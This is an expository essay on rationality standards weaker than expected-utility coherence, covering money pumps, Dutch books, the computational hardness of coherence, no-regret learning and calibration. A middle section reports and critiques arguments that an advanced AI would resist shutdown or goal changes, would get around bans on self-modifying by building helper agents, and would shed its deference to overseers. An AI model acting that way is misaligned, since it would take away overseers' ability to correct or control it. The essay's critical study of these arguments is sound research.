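# Resisting bounded adversaries: a weaker standard of rationality than expected-utility coherence

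## Sure losses, coherence and the limits of computation

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. An agent can be anything with beliefs and preferences, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Under expected utility theory, the orthodox view, the agent assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is (a utility), weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. An agent has expected-utility coherence when a single utility function and a single probability distribution account for all of its preferences in this way.

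One of the main arguments for coherence is that nobody, however clever, can lead a fully coherent agent into a sure loss through trades or bets that it accepts on its own terms. But full coherence takes more computation than any person or machine has. Several theorists have therefore proposed a lower standard, under which an agent need only prevent limited adversaries, such as traders whose strategies a computer can calculate quickly, from profiting from it without bound. Whether that is enough is in dispute.

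### The money pump and the Dutch book

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay at least $1 to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1, and it accepts each offer. The agent now has A again and is $3 poorer, and nothing in its preferences prevents another round. Philosophers and economists call such a series of trades a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a defence of expected utility theory, gives the example of a newly hired professor who pays the dean $20 a time to swap between three contracts that differ in rank and salary, and who has paid $60 by the time the original contract comes back.

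This simple pump fails against an agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance. The agent can see that once it holds B it will pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A minus the fees. It prefers C to that, and stops trading when it has C. Gustafsson answers with a pump that puts the payment first. The agent holds A, and the exploiter offers to let it keep A for good if it pays a small sum now. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer B, and if the agent refuses that too, C. At the last step the agent would take C over A, so refusing B means getting C. Since the agent prefers B to C, it would take B. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and the agent prefers A minus the small sum to B. So it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by turning down all three offers.

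Beliefs can also produce a sure loss. An agent that assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain will consider 60 cents a fair price for each of two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both for $1.20, exactly one pays, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss.

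The Dutch book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out, generalises this example. Any betting odds that break the axioms of probability allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. The axioms forbid negative probabilities, give certain truths a probability of 1, and make the probabilities of two incompatible events add up to the probability that one or the other happens. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that odds that obey the axioms allow no such set if the number of bets is finite. The converse matters as much as the theorem, because there would be little point in obeying the axioms if the agent were still just as exposed to sure losses.

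### The four axioms

The standard account of coherent preference comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 considered an agent choosing among lotteries, that is, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They laid down four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. There is no pair that it cannot rank.
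2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery with some chance of B, and otherwise C, is at least as good as a lottery with the same chance of A, and otherwise C.

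Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum over outcomes of probability times utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) derives utilities for three holidays as an example. Someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has 3/4. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where the probabilities aren't given, so that the agent's choices reveal its beliefs as well as its utilities.

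Money-pump arguments offer one reason to obey the axioms. By Gustafsson's definition, such an argument must show that an otherwise rational agent who violates a given axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what decisions it would face. He thinks such arguments work for completeness, transitivity and independence, but that only something close to a money pump exists for continuity. Dutch-book arguments apply similar reasoning to beliefs. The forum essay *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that these arguments don't constrain preferences, so an agent with coherent probabilities may still have cyclic preferences.

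Both kinds of argument are about whether an agent could be made to lose, not whether it will. An agent with incoherent probabilities can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookie. It could even be offered the opposite bets, which would guarantee it a gain. Defenders therefore treat the possible loss as a symptom of a defect in the agent's attitudes, and critics ask why a remote possibility should count as a defect.

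Completeness has the weakest intuitive support of the axioms. It requires a rational agent to be able to rank, for example, two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, since the agent will choose something. But most philosophers take preferences to be judgements, and many of them think a rational agent need not have a judgement about every pair of options. A common compromise, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, allows gaps in an agent's preferences if they could be filled without violating the other axioms.

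For bets on events, at least, incomplete preferences do not by themselves expose an agent to a sure loss. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, drop completeness and require only that no opponent have a sure profit. In their version of a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, this holds exactly when at least one probability distribution gives every bet the agent accepts a non-negative expected value. Consider an agent that will buy a $1 rain ticket for 50 cents or less and sell one for 70 cents or more, but will not trade in between. Every probability of rain from 50% to 70% supports its bets, so no one can make a Dutch book against it, even though it has no single probability of rain. Trades in goods are a harder case, because there is a money pump designed to exploit incomplete preferences.

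### Why no real agent can comply

Anyone who knows what pi is has all the information needed to settle whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, and lacks only the calculation. The probability axioms do not allow this kind of ignorance. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and every statement implies every mathematical truth. So if the digit is a 7, a coherent agent must be at least as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*. If the digit is not a 7, the agent must give the claim zero probability.

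Coherence here requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), the economist Barton Lipman gives the example of an agent choosing between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not a 1, the usual economic analysis predicts that a rational agent who knows this rule will take the box. Lipman traces the problem to the way the theory represents uncertainty, as a probability distribution over logically consistent states of the world. The box is not empty in any of those states, so the theory treats it as identical to $200 in cash and cannot represent the agent's uncertainty about the digit.

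Savage remarked in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with his theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected that any attempt to allow for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking, responding to this remark, argued that the problem was entirely general. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a certain 0.6 and an option that pays the value, 0 or 1, of the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit of pi. Bayesian decision theory's only advice is to work out the digit, which nobody can do. The sensible course is surely to take the 0.6, since the digit is as good as a coin toss to anyone who cannot compute it.

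An agent might try to keep its probabilities consistent by checking them against one another. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) analyzes how hard this check is. Given a list of logical sentences, each with a probability, the problem is to decide whether any single distribution over the possible combinations of true and false yields all those probabilities. This is easy in a small case. If A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.3, then "if A then B" cannot have 0.6, because it is true only when A is false or B is true, and the probabilities of those two add up to only 0.5. But n basic claims have 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, which is more than a billion when n is 30.

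Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that checking whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about coherence. The hard problem is to decide whether the points of a network can be painted in three colours so that no two connected points match. For each point, the sentences "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue" each get probability 1/3. The rules that no point has two colours and no connected pair shares one get probability 1. If a legal colouring exists, rotating its colours produces two more, and giving each of the three colourings probability 1/3 satisfies every requirement. If none exists, the probabilities are incoherent. An agent that could always check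 its own coherence quickly could therefore solve every such colouring problem quickly.

The result is about worst cases, and the same paper gives fast methods for some simple patterns of sentences. The result also covers only propositional logic, which combines a finite stock of claims using "and", "or" and "not". The problem is harder in richer languages, because no mechanical procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth.

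### What a weaker standard has to specify

One way to relax the demand, which Hacking took, is to reconsider what makes a loss "sure". Pettigrew (2020) develops this idea in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, where a choice is irrational only if some alternative does better in every world that the agent has not yet ruled out. Those worlds may include logically impossible ones, so a first-year student who has not finished the truth table for a complicated tautology can doubt it without being irrational. Pettigrew still holds agents without computational limits to the original standard.

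The other way is to look at the opponent. A bookie who also cannot compute the digit of pi does not know which side of the bet to take. Even recognising a Dutch book can be hard. A comment under the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* describes a book of n tickets on n logical statements, each ticket costing $1 and paying $(n + 1) if its statement is true. Buying them all guarantees a profit exactly when at least one of the statements is bound to be true, and deciding that is as hard as the standard NP-complete problems. So if the agent's computing power is limited, it seems fair to limit the adversary's too. Gustafsson, who does not favour weaker standards, likewise excludes exploiters with inside knowledge, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. Such losses are still real, though. An agent that gives each possible digit a probability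 of 10% will lose steadily to an opponent with a computer fast enough to find the right one.

Anyone who proposes a standard of this kind has to make five choices.

1. Who is the adversary? The Dutch book theorem covers every possible bookie. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only trading strategies that an algorithm can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues replace the trader with a set of rival hypotheses, each of which recommends actions and promises rewards. The set might contain every rule computable within a given time, or every program of up to 8 megabytes.
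2. What does the adversary see? It may know the agent's current probabilities, its past choices, or its source code. An opponent that adapts to what the agent has done is more dangerous than one whose moves do not depend on the agent.
3. What may it risk? A bookie with a Dutch book risks nothing. A gambler with unlimited credit can double the stake after each loss until a win comes, and so appear to beat perfectly fair odds, which is why Garrabrant and colleagues count only traders with a finite tolerance for risk. Nau and McCardle restrict the size of the bets instead: their opponent chooses the stake, but it has to be small.
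4. What counts as a win? In the classical argument a certain loss of one cent is enough to convict the agent. In logical induction the trader must earn unbounded profits, so that an agent can lose a finite sum, even a large one, and still pass.
5. Over what period? A Dutch book does its damage at once. The guarantees of logical induction hold only in the limit, and its inventors concede that their bounds on how soon they take effect are poor. An agent that meets the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues also avoids Dutch books in the limit, and need not bet sensibly on digits of pi at the start.

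These choices interact. For example, a theorist who lets the adversary see more may have to accept a weaker notion of winning or a longer wait before any guarantee applies.

### Two properties that designers of AI agents want

An agent has incomplete preferences if there are pairs of options that it neither ranks nor finds equally good. This differs from indifference, where a small improvement to one option is enough to decide the choice. Someone who finds two holidays exactly equal will pick the one that adds a free breakfast, but someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine will not usually decide because the hospital offers $10 more. Deference means acting on an overseer's instruction or correction, including an order to shut down, when the agent's own estimate favours something else. The overseer is whoever has the authority to give such orders.

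Developers want an AI agent to defer to humans because they cannot be certain that they have given it the right goals. An agent that always acts on its own estimate of what is best will pursue a mistaken goal as readily as a good one. It also has a motive to resist correction, because being switched off will usually leave it with less of whatever its utility function rewards. Incomplete preferences are one proposed remedy. If the agent has no preference between a short run that ends in shutdown and a longer one, and small improvements to either do not create a preference, then it has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid the shutdown. Some designers also want incomplete preferences because the people for whom the agent acts have gaps in their own values, and a complete ranking would force it to invent an answer where they have none.

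Both properties fit badly with the classical standard. Incomplete preferences violate its first axiom. A deferring agent gives up the option it rates higher because someone else tells it to, which at first looks much like accepting a losing trade. If only full coherence protects against exploitation, anyone who finds a gap in an agent's preferences can exploit it.

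## The case that only full coherence is safe

On one influential view, a capable agent would soon close such a gap. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will come to approximate rational economic behaviour and protect its utility function from change, unless its designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made the case for general readers in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Gustafsson's book is not about AI, but it contains the most careful version of the money-pump arguments the view draws on.

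The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that departs from coherence will, in some possible situation, lose something it values and get nothing for it.
2. Other agents profit from such losses, and they get better at finding them.
3. A capable agent notices its losses, including those that nobody has yet caused, and removes the source.
4. Capable agents therefore end up coherent, or at least look coherent to anyone less capable.

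### Losses without a bookie

Yudkowsky's examples show that incoherence can do harm even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one person, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer people and spends $900,000 more than if he had done the reverse. To avoid every mistake of this kind, his choices have to fit some constant price per life, even if he has no such price in mind, allowing for options that exceed his remaining budget. Yudkowsky calls a strategy dominated if some other strategy does strictly better, and he holds that an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of values must be following a dominated strategy.

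A similar problem arises with risk. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut in half, so holding both preferences violates the independence axiom. Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings, A for the certain $1 million and B for the 90% chance of $5 million, and a coin toss that decides whether the person gets to play at all. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the person faces the 50% and 45% chances and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the toss goes well, the person now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. If the toss goes badly, the person wins nothing and has still lost the first penny. Either way, the person would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

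These sums are tiny, but they could be much larger. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a longer pump in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays upfront, handing over more than $1 million for something it could have kept for free. The agent's preferences only need to stay the same when all the options become slightly cheaper or more expensive.

### Pressure from outside and from within

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on his paper, Omohundro (2009) describes how such losses would shrink. Adversaries have an incentive to look for an agent's irrationalities and use them to take its money, and competing species do something similar in evolution. But markets and natural selection correct only the mistakes that competitors are currently exploiting. A system that can examine and rewrite its own code can also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro expects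 it to remove all of them, provided this does not take too many resources.

He doubts that designers could prevent this by forbidding a system to modify itself. If self-modification serves its goals, the system will look for a way around the prohibition. It might build a second agent to do the forbidden computation, or run a new layer of software on top of the old code.

Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained ideas about AI, has a related argument that does not depend on self-modification alone. Its page *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* argues that the practical ways of producing a very powerful agent involve strong and general optimisation, and that such an agent would also optimise itself. The page allows for an exception, in which developers apply a lot of computing power to known algorithms and somehow stop the result from modifying itself or building other agents.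 Yudkowsky gave the main claim a 75% probability. Even if it is true, general pressure to perform well favours coherence only where incoherence makes performance worse.

### Coherent to whom?

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but argues that if a powerful machine goes in circles because the circle is too hard for it to detect, people will not detect it either. To them, the machine will look like an agent with consistent preferences, and they may as well model it as one.

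This reply rests on an idea that Yudkowsky calls efficiency. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* includes some properties that depend on how an agent compares with human ability, and efficiency is also relative. An agent is efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot identify any systematic error in its estimates, or any strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. For example, a strong chess program is efficient relative to a club player. Some of its moves are not the best available, and a stronger program could identify them, but a club player who thinks the program has blundered should expect to be wrong.

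The last step of the argument is therefore only that no adversary weaker than the agent can find a loss to exploit. In some ways this standard is stricter than logical induction, because a single identifiable mistake is enough to fail, even while the agent is still learning. But Yudkowsky's claim is much less precise. He does not specify how much computation the observer has or whether it can see the agent's code, and he does not prove that any particular agent meets the standard.

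Looking coherent to weaker observers also protects an agent from fewer opponents than full coherence is meant to. An AI system could be efficient relative to every human and still lose money to a rival system of equal ability, or to a person with access to one. So someone who claims that only full coherence is safe, but then settles for agents that merely look coherent to weaker observers, has accepted that less than full coherence can be safe enough against those observers.

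### Why gaps and deference look unstable

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because then it would play no more chess, and it will resist having draughts added to its goal, because then it would play less. He lists three exceptions: a utility function could refer to its own stored value, a system might delete parts of its utility function to save memory, and a system might add a taste for revenge to deter attackers. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds some cases of duress, such as a destitute system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, or a defeated military system that accepts new goals to avoid destruction. None of these is close to a standing willingness to accept correction from an overseer.

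Holders of this view expect deference to fade for the same reason. An agent looking for avoidable losses will notice each time it gave up an option it rated higher in order to obey, and will have a reason to remove or get around its rule of obedience. Yudkowsky has therefore described willingness to accept correction as unnatural in a system that picks actions by their results.

Efficiency relative to the overseer does not support the prediction that deference will fade. An overseer who gives a bad order usually thinks it is a good one, and so cannot see the agent's obedience as a loss. The prediction has to rest on what the agent notices about itself.

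An outside adversary can also exploit an agent's incomplete preferences with a money pump. If the agent fills the gaps to protect itself, it will usually acquire a preference about when it shuts down, which its designers wanted to avoid.

### What the theorems prove

*There are no coherence theorems*, posted by Elliott Thornley in 2023, disputes the first step. People who make this argument often cite theorems that they say show an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a dominated strategy. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes the general form of such results in much the same way. Thornley reviewed the theorems usually cited and concluded that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, does not show that an agent that violates their axioms will lose anything.

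One reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that it never mentions that theorem and that critics who attack the theorem miss the point. Yudkowsky himself names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument, though he admits he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration. Wald's theorem concerns policies, which are rules for choosing an action given what one observes. A policy is undominated if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. The theorem states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability.

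This result is about dominated strategies, as the argument requires. But Thornley points out that it assumes the agent's preferences over outcomes in each set of circumstances are complete and transitive. It therefore cannot show that an agent with incomplete preferences must complete them. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim more exactly: maximising expected utility is the only way to play a game without being dominated. The post proves that this is false in general.

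A reader of Thornley's post objected that one might as well deny that there are any impossibility theorems about voting. The comparison is fair in that every theorem has assumptions, but completeness is both an assumption of Wald's theorem and one of the things in dispute. Defending completeness requires a money-pump argument instead, and a critic can reject the premises of those arguments. Gustafsson, for instance, assumes that only the options still open should affect a choice, so an agent may not turn down an offer because of what it passed up earlier.

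Continuity is a problem even for Gustafsson. Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, explains why the best available argument for this axiom falls short. Consider an agent that likes A best, then B, then C, but will never give up B for a gamble that carries any risk of C. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% chance or any smaller one. That may be foolish, but the penny buys a lower chance of C, so this is not a sure loss. Bales adds that a capable AI system might well behave like this if its designers gave it a goal under which some outcomes are infinitely bad.

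### Coherence without goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that even if advanced AI systems are coherent, very little follows about what they will do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others. Even a machine that only twitches could be maximising expected utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not money-pumped her, because she cared about the trip.

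If Shah is right, the chess robot's resistance to being switched off comes from its goal, not its coherence. A coherent agent might instead value being switched off on request. By the same reasoning, nobody can show that an exploiter's trades left an agent worse off without knowing which outcomes the agent treats as different.

Gustafsson deals with a similar problem by counting two outcomes as different only if a rational agent is permitted to care about the difference. That works for a theory of rationality, and it would rule out most of the strange utility functions that make a money pump disappear. It is less useful for predictions about machines, because they might care about things that no rational agent is permitted to care about.

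The better reply concerns which utility functions are likely. Katja Grace, who wrote the second AI Impacts article, sets out Shah's argument and still concludes that there is a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Yudkowsky's examples all start with an agent that wants something ordinary, such as fruit or saved lives, and developers do tend to train AI systems to produce results of that kind. Bales agrees that the argument can become informative if one adds constraints on the utility function, perhaps by studying current training methods or assuming that simple goals are more likely. But much of the prediction then comes from those constraints, because coherence alone doesn't determine whether an agent will resist correction.

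### Exploitable, exploited and changed

The argument from exploitation to coherence works only if an agent is exploitable in principle, meets someone who exploits it, and changes as a result.

Gustafsson defends only the first. He holds that whether an agent is rational cannot depend on luck, so preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. He says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects, so his book could be entirely correct without supporting any forecast about AI.

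Bales notes that an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to carry out the trades. If an agent has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone who can get hold of the mineral can exploit those preferences. These conditions may be easier to meet with software than with people, since anyone who has a copy of an AI agent can try out thousands of offers on it. But an opponent that determined could also use fraud, threats or better information, all of which work even against a perfectly coherent agent.

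Coherent agents can also lose as a group. Nau and McCardle's *Coherent Behavior in Games* (1990) distinguishes strategies that expose one player to a sure loss from those that expose several players jointly. In the second case, each player may be individually coherent, but some are in effect betting that others will not be. An outside observer who trades with two or more of them at once can make a guaranteed profit.

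Even regular exploitation might not lead an agent to change. Bales gives the example of company boards that decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even though none of its members does. Firms have long been under competitive pressure, and many still vote this way. Presumably either boards rarely face money pumps or voting has benefits that are worth the risk. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, which suggests that richer preferences may be harder to keep consistent.

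Removing incoherence also takes effort that could go into better forecasts, and some of the computation is infeasible. Gustafsson partly answers this objection for preferences. He compares a complete set of preferences to a calculator, which does not store every sum but has a short procedure for working out any sum on demand. Similarly, a program that scores each option and picks the highest score has complete and transitive preferences by design. The hardness results apply to keeping the probabilities behind those scores consistent with logic, which is the computationally demanding part.

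The agent may not regard a repair as an improvement. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor coherent, it has to reverse one of these preferences, say by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to give up C and get A, which leaves it worse off by the original system's preferences. This is awkward for Omohundro's account, in which a system both protects its current goals and removes its inconsistencies, because this system cannot do both.

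Omohundro did add the condition that the repairs must not take too many resources. Bales suggests only that AI systems will come under some pressure to approximate expected-utility maximisers, mostly in situations they often face and where someone is likely to exploit them. They might, for example, become immune to the kinds of exploitation that humans are capable of. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that a powerful system will look coherent to people, and neither version requires full coherence. An agent could keep a gap in its preferences if exploiting it is difficult or rarely worthwhile. Whether it would keep deferring depends instead on whether it counts obedience as a loss.

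## No-regret learning and calibration: guarantees without a world model

The oldest of the weaker standards compares an agent's record over many rounds of choice with the record of some simple alternative. The agent need not have probabilities, and any it has need not be coherent. In 1957 the statistician James Hannan showed that an agent can, in the long run, do about as well as the best of a fixed list of alternatives without knowing anything about what is coming. Computer scientists call this property no regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline 2026), a review for economists, describes it as a relaxed notion of rationality that algorithms can easily achieve.

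### External regret and swap regret

In the basic setting, a learner picks one of N actions in each of T rounds. It then sees what every action would have paid in that round and collects the payoff of the one it picked. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and there are no other assumptions about them. They may follow a pattern or no pattern, or an adversary who knows the learner's method and all its past moves may choose them. Let $u_t(a)$ be the payoff of action a in round t, and $a_t$ the action the learner took. External regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the single best fixed action throughout:

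$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t)$$

Swap regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with a fixed alternative. The rule f below names a replacement for every action, and the maximum runs over all such rules:

$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_t(f(a_t)) - u_t(a_t) \right]$$

External regret considers only rules that replace every action with the same one. Swap regret allows these rules and others, so it is always at least as large as external regret. A learner has no external regret, or no swap regret, if the average regret of that kind per round goes to zero or below as the number of rounds T grows, whatever the payoffs.

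Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 50 wet days and cycles on 50 dry ones. On wet days the bus takes 40 minutes, the bicycle 60 and the train 30. On dry days they take 40, 20 and 50. The commuter averages 30 minutes, while using any one of the three every day would have averaged 40, so there is no external regret. But taking the train instead of the bus would have saved 10 minutes on each wet day, so the swap regret is 500 minutes. Hartline relays the interpretation that a learner who acts differently on different days reveals that it had some information about what kind of day it was, and that low swap regret means it has made full use of that information.

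Playing whichever action has earned the most so far works if the payoffs come from a fixed random process, but an adversary can defeat this and every other deterministic method. The adversary works out the learner's next choice, then gives that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. After T rounds the learner has earned nothing. At least one action was the learner's choice in no more than half the rounds, so playing it throughout would have earned at least T/2. The learner therefore has to randomise, and the adversary must not see the result of the draw before setting the payoffs.

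### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge, also known as exponential weights, dates from the 1990s and works as follows.

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Pick an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. When the payoffs arrive, multiply each action's weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where u is what that action paid (or would have paid) and η is a learning rate chosen in advance.
4. Go back to step 2.

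Hartline gives a four-round example of Hedge with two actions, in which a payoff of 1 doubles an action's weight. The first action pays 1 in rounds one and two, and the second pays 1 in rounds three and four. Hedge puts probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/5 and 1/3 on the paying action in the four rounds, for an expected total of 1.7. Playing either action throughout gives a total of 2.

The proof that Hedge has low external regret keeps track of the total weight. This starts at N. At the end it is at least as large as the best action's own weight, which is $e^{\eta U}$ if that action would have earned U in all. In each round the total grows by a factor that depends on the learner's expected payoff g in that round, and a standard inequality caps the factor at $e^{\eta g + \eta^2/8}$. Multiplying the factors over all rounds and taking logarithms gives

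$$R_{\text{ext}} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

where the left side is now the expected regret. The first term is the cost of learning slowly and the second is the cost of overreacting to noise. They balance when η is $\sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{(T/2) \ln N}$. The result comes from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it for payoffs on any scale.

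With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.043, so a payoff of 1 raises an action's weight by about 4%. The regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 a round. Over a million rounds it is at most about 1,073, or 0.0011 a round. The number of actions matters much less than the number of rounds. Increasing the actions from 10 to a million raises the bound for 10,000 rounds only to 263.

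These figures are for a learner that knows T in advance. A learner that doesn't can lower its learning rate over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for this version, or about 152 in the first example. The problem is harder when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, as most real agents do. It can then divide each payoff by the probability with which it chose that action, which gives estimates that are right on average, and occasionally try actions at random so that none goes untested. Hartline quotes a bound of $2.63\sqrt{(N/T)\ln N}$ a round for this method. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 13%, about twelve times the bound with full information.

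Low swap regret also takes more work. In 2007, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to get it from Hedge. The learner runs N copies of Hedge, one for each action, with each copy handling the rounds in which the learner plays its action. In every round, each copy recommends a set of probabilities over the actions. The learner then finds probabilities for which drawing an action directly is equivalent to drawing a copy and then drawing an action from that copy's recommendation. Such probabilities always exist and are routine to calculate. Since each copy has low external regret on its own rounds, no replacement for its action would have done much better in them. The best version of this bound is $2\sqrt{(N \ln N)/T}$ per round, or just under 10% in the same example.

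### Calibration as a betting game

An agent can also make forecasts and act on them. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance of rain. Let n(p) be the number of rounds in which the forecast was p, and m(p) the number of those in which the event happened. The usual measure of calibration error is

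$$\text{calerr}(T) = \sum_{p} \left| m(p) - p \cdot n(p) \right|$$

This sum can be read as winnings from bets. Suppose the forecaster has to buy or sell, at a price equal to its forecast, tickets that pay one dollar if it rains. It forecasts 30% on 100 days, and rain falls on 45 of them. A bettor who buys a ticket on each of those 100 days pays 30 dollars, collects 45 and is 15 dollars ahead. If rain had fallen on only 15 of the days, a bettor who sold a ticket on each day would be 15 dollars ahead instead. Each forecast therefore adds to the sum what a bettor would have won by taking the same side on every day with that forecast, whichever side turned out to be profitable. If the sum grows more slowly than T, no bettor can win at a steady rate by always taking the same side when the forecast is 30%, or any other single value.

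Calibration is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a place where it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second half. Forecasting 100% throughout the first half and 0% throughout the second is perfectly calibrated, but so is forecasting 50% every day.

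Calibration is useful because other people can take the forecasts at face value. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine a traveller who hears the rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. If the forecast is calibrated, the traveller can rely on it without first studying the city's past weather. A timid traveller can unpack an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 20%, and a hardy one only when it exceeds 99%.

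### Why the forecaster has to randomise

No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every sequence of events. David Oakes and Philip Dawid both published arguments for this in 1985. The standard counterexample is a sequence in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It rains every time the forecaster gives, say, 40%, and never when it gives 60%, so the average error is at least 50 percentage points. A bettor who knows the rule wins at least 50 cents a day. Such a sequence exists for every deterministic method, because the method determines the next forecast.

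Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that randomising solves the problem. Their forecaster draws each forecast at random, and whoever controls the weather may know the probabilities of the draw but not its result. The forecaster can keep its average calibration error as small as it likes in the long run, whatever the weather. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper circulated as a report in 1991 and was published in 1998.

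Hart's own proof, which he found in 1995, treats forecasting as a game against a rainmaker. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it would know the chance of rain each day and could announce it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds an average error of at most 1/(2N), and chance adds at most half the square root of N/T, where T is the number of days. With T equal to N<sup>3</sup>, the two add up to 1/N. So the forecaster has a good reply to every rainmaker strategy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games, a single randomised strategy then achieves the same bound against every rainmaker. Lowering the bound to 10 percentage points takes 1,000 days, and lowering it to 1 point takes a million.

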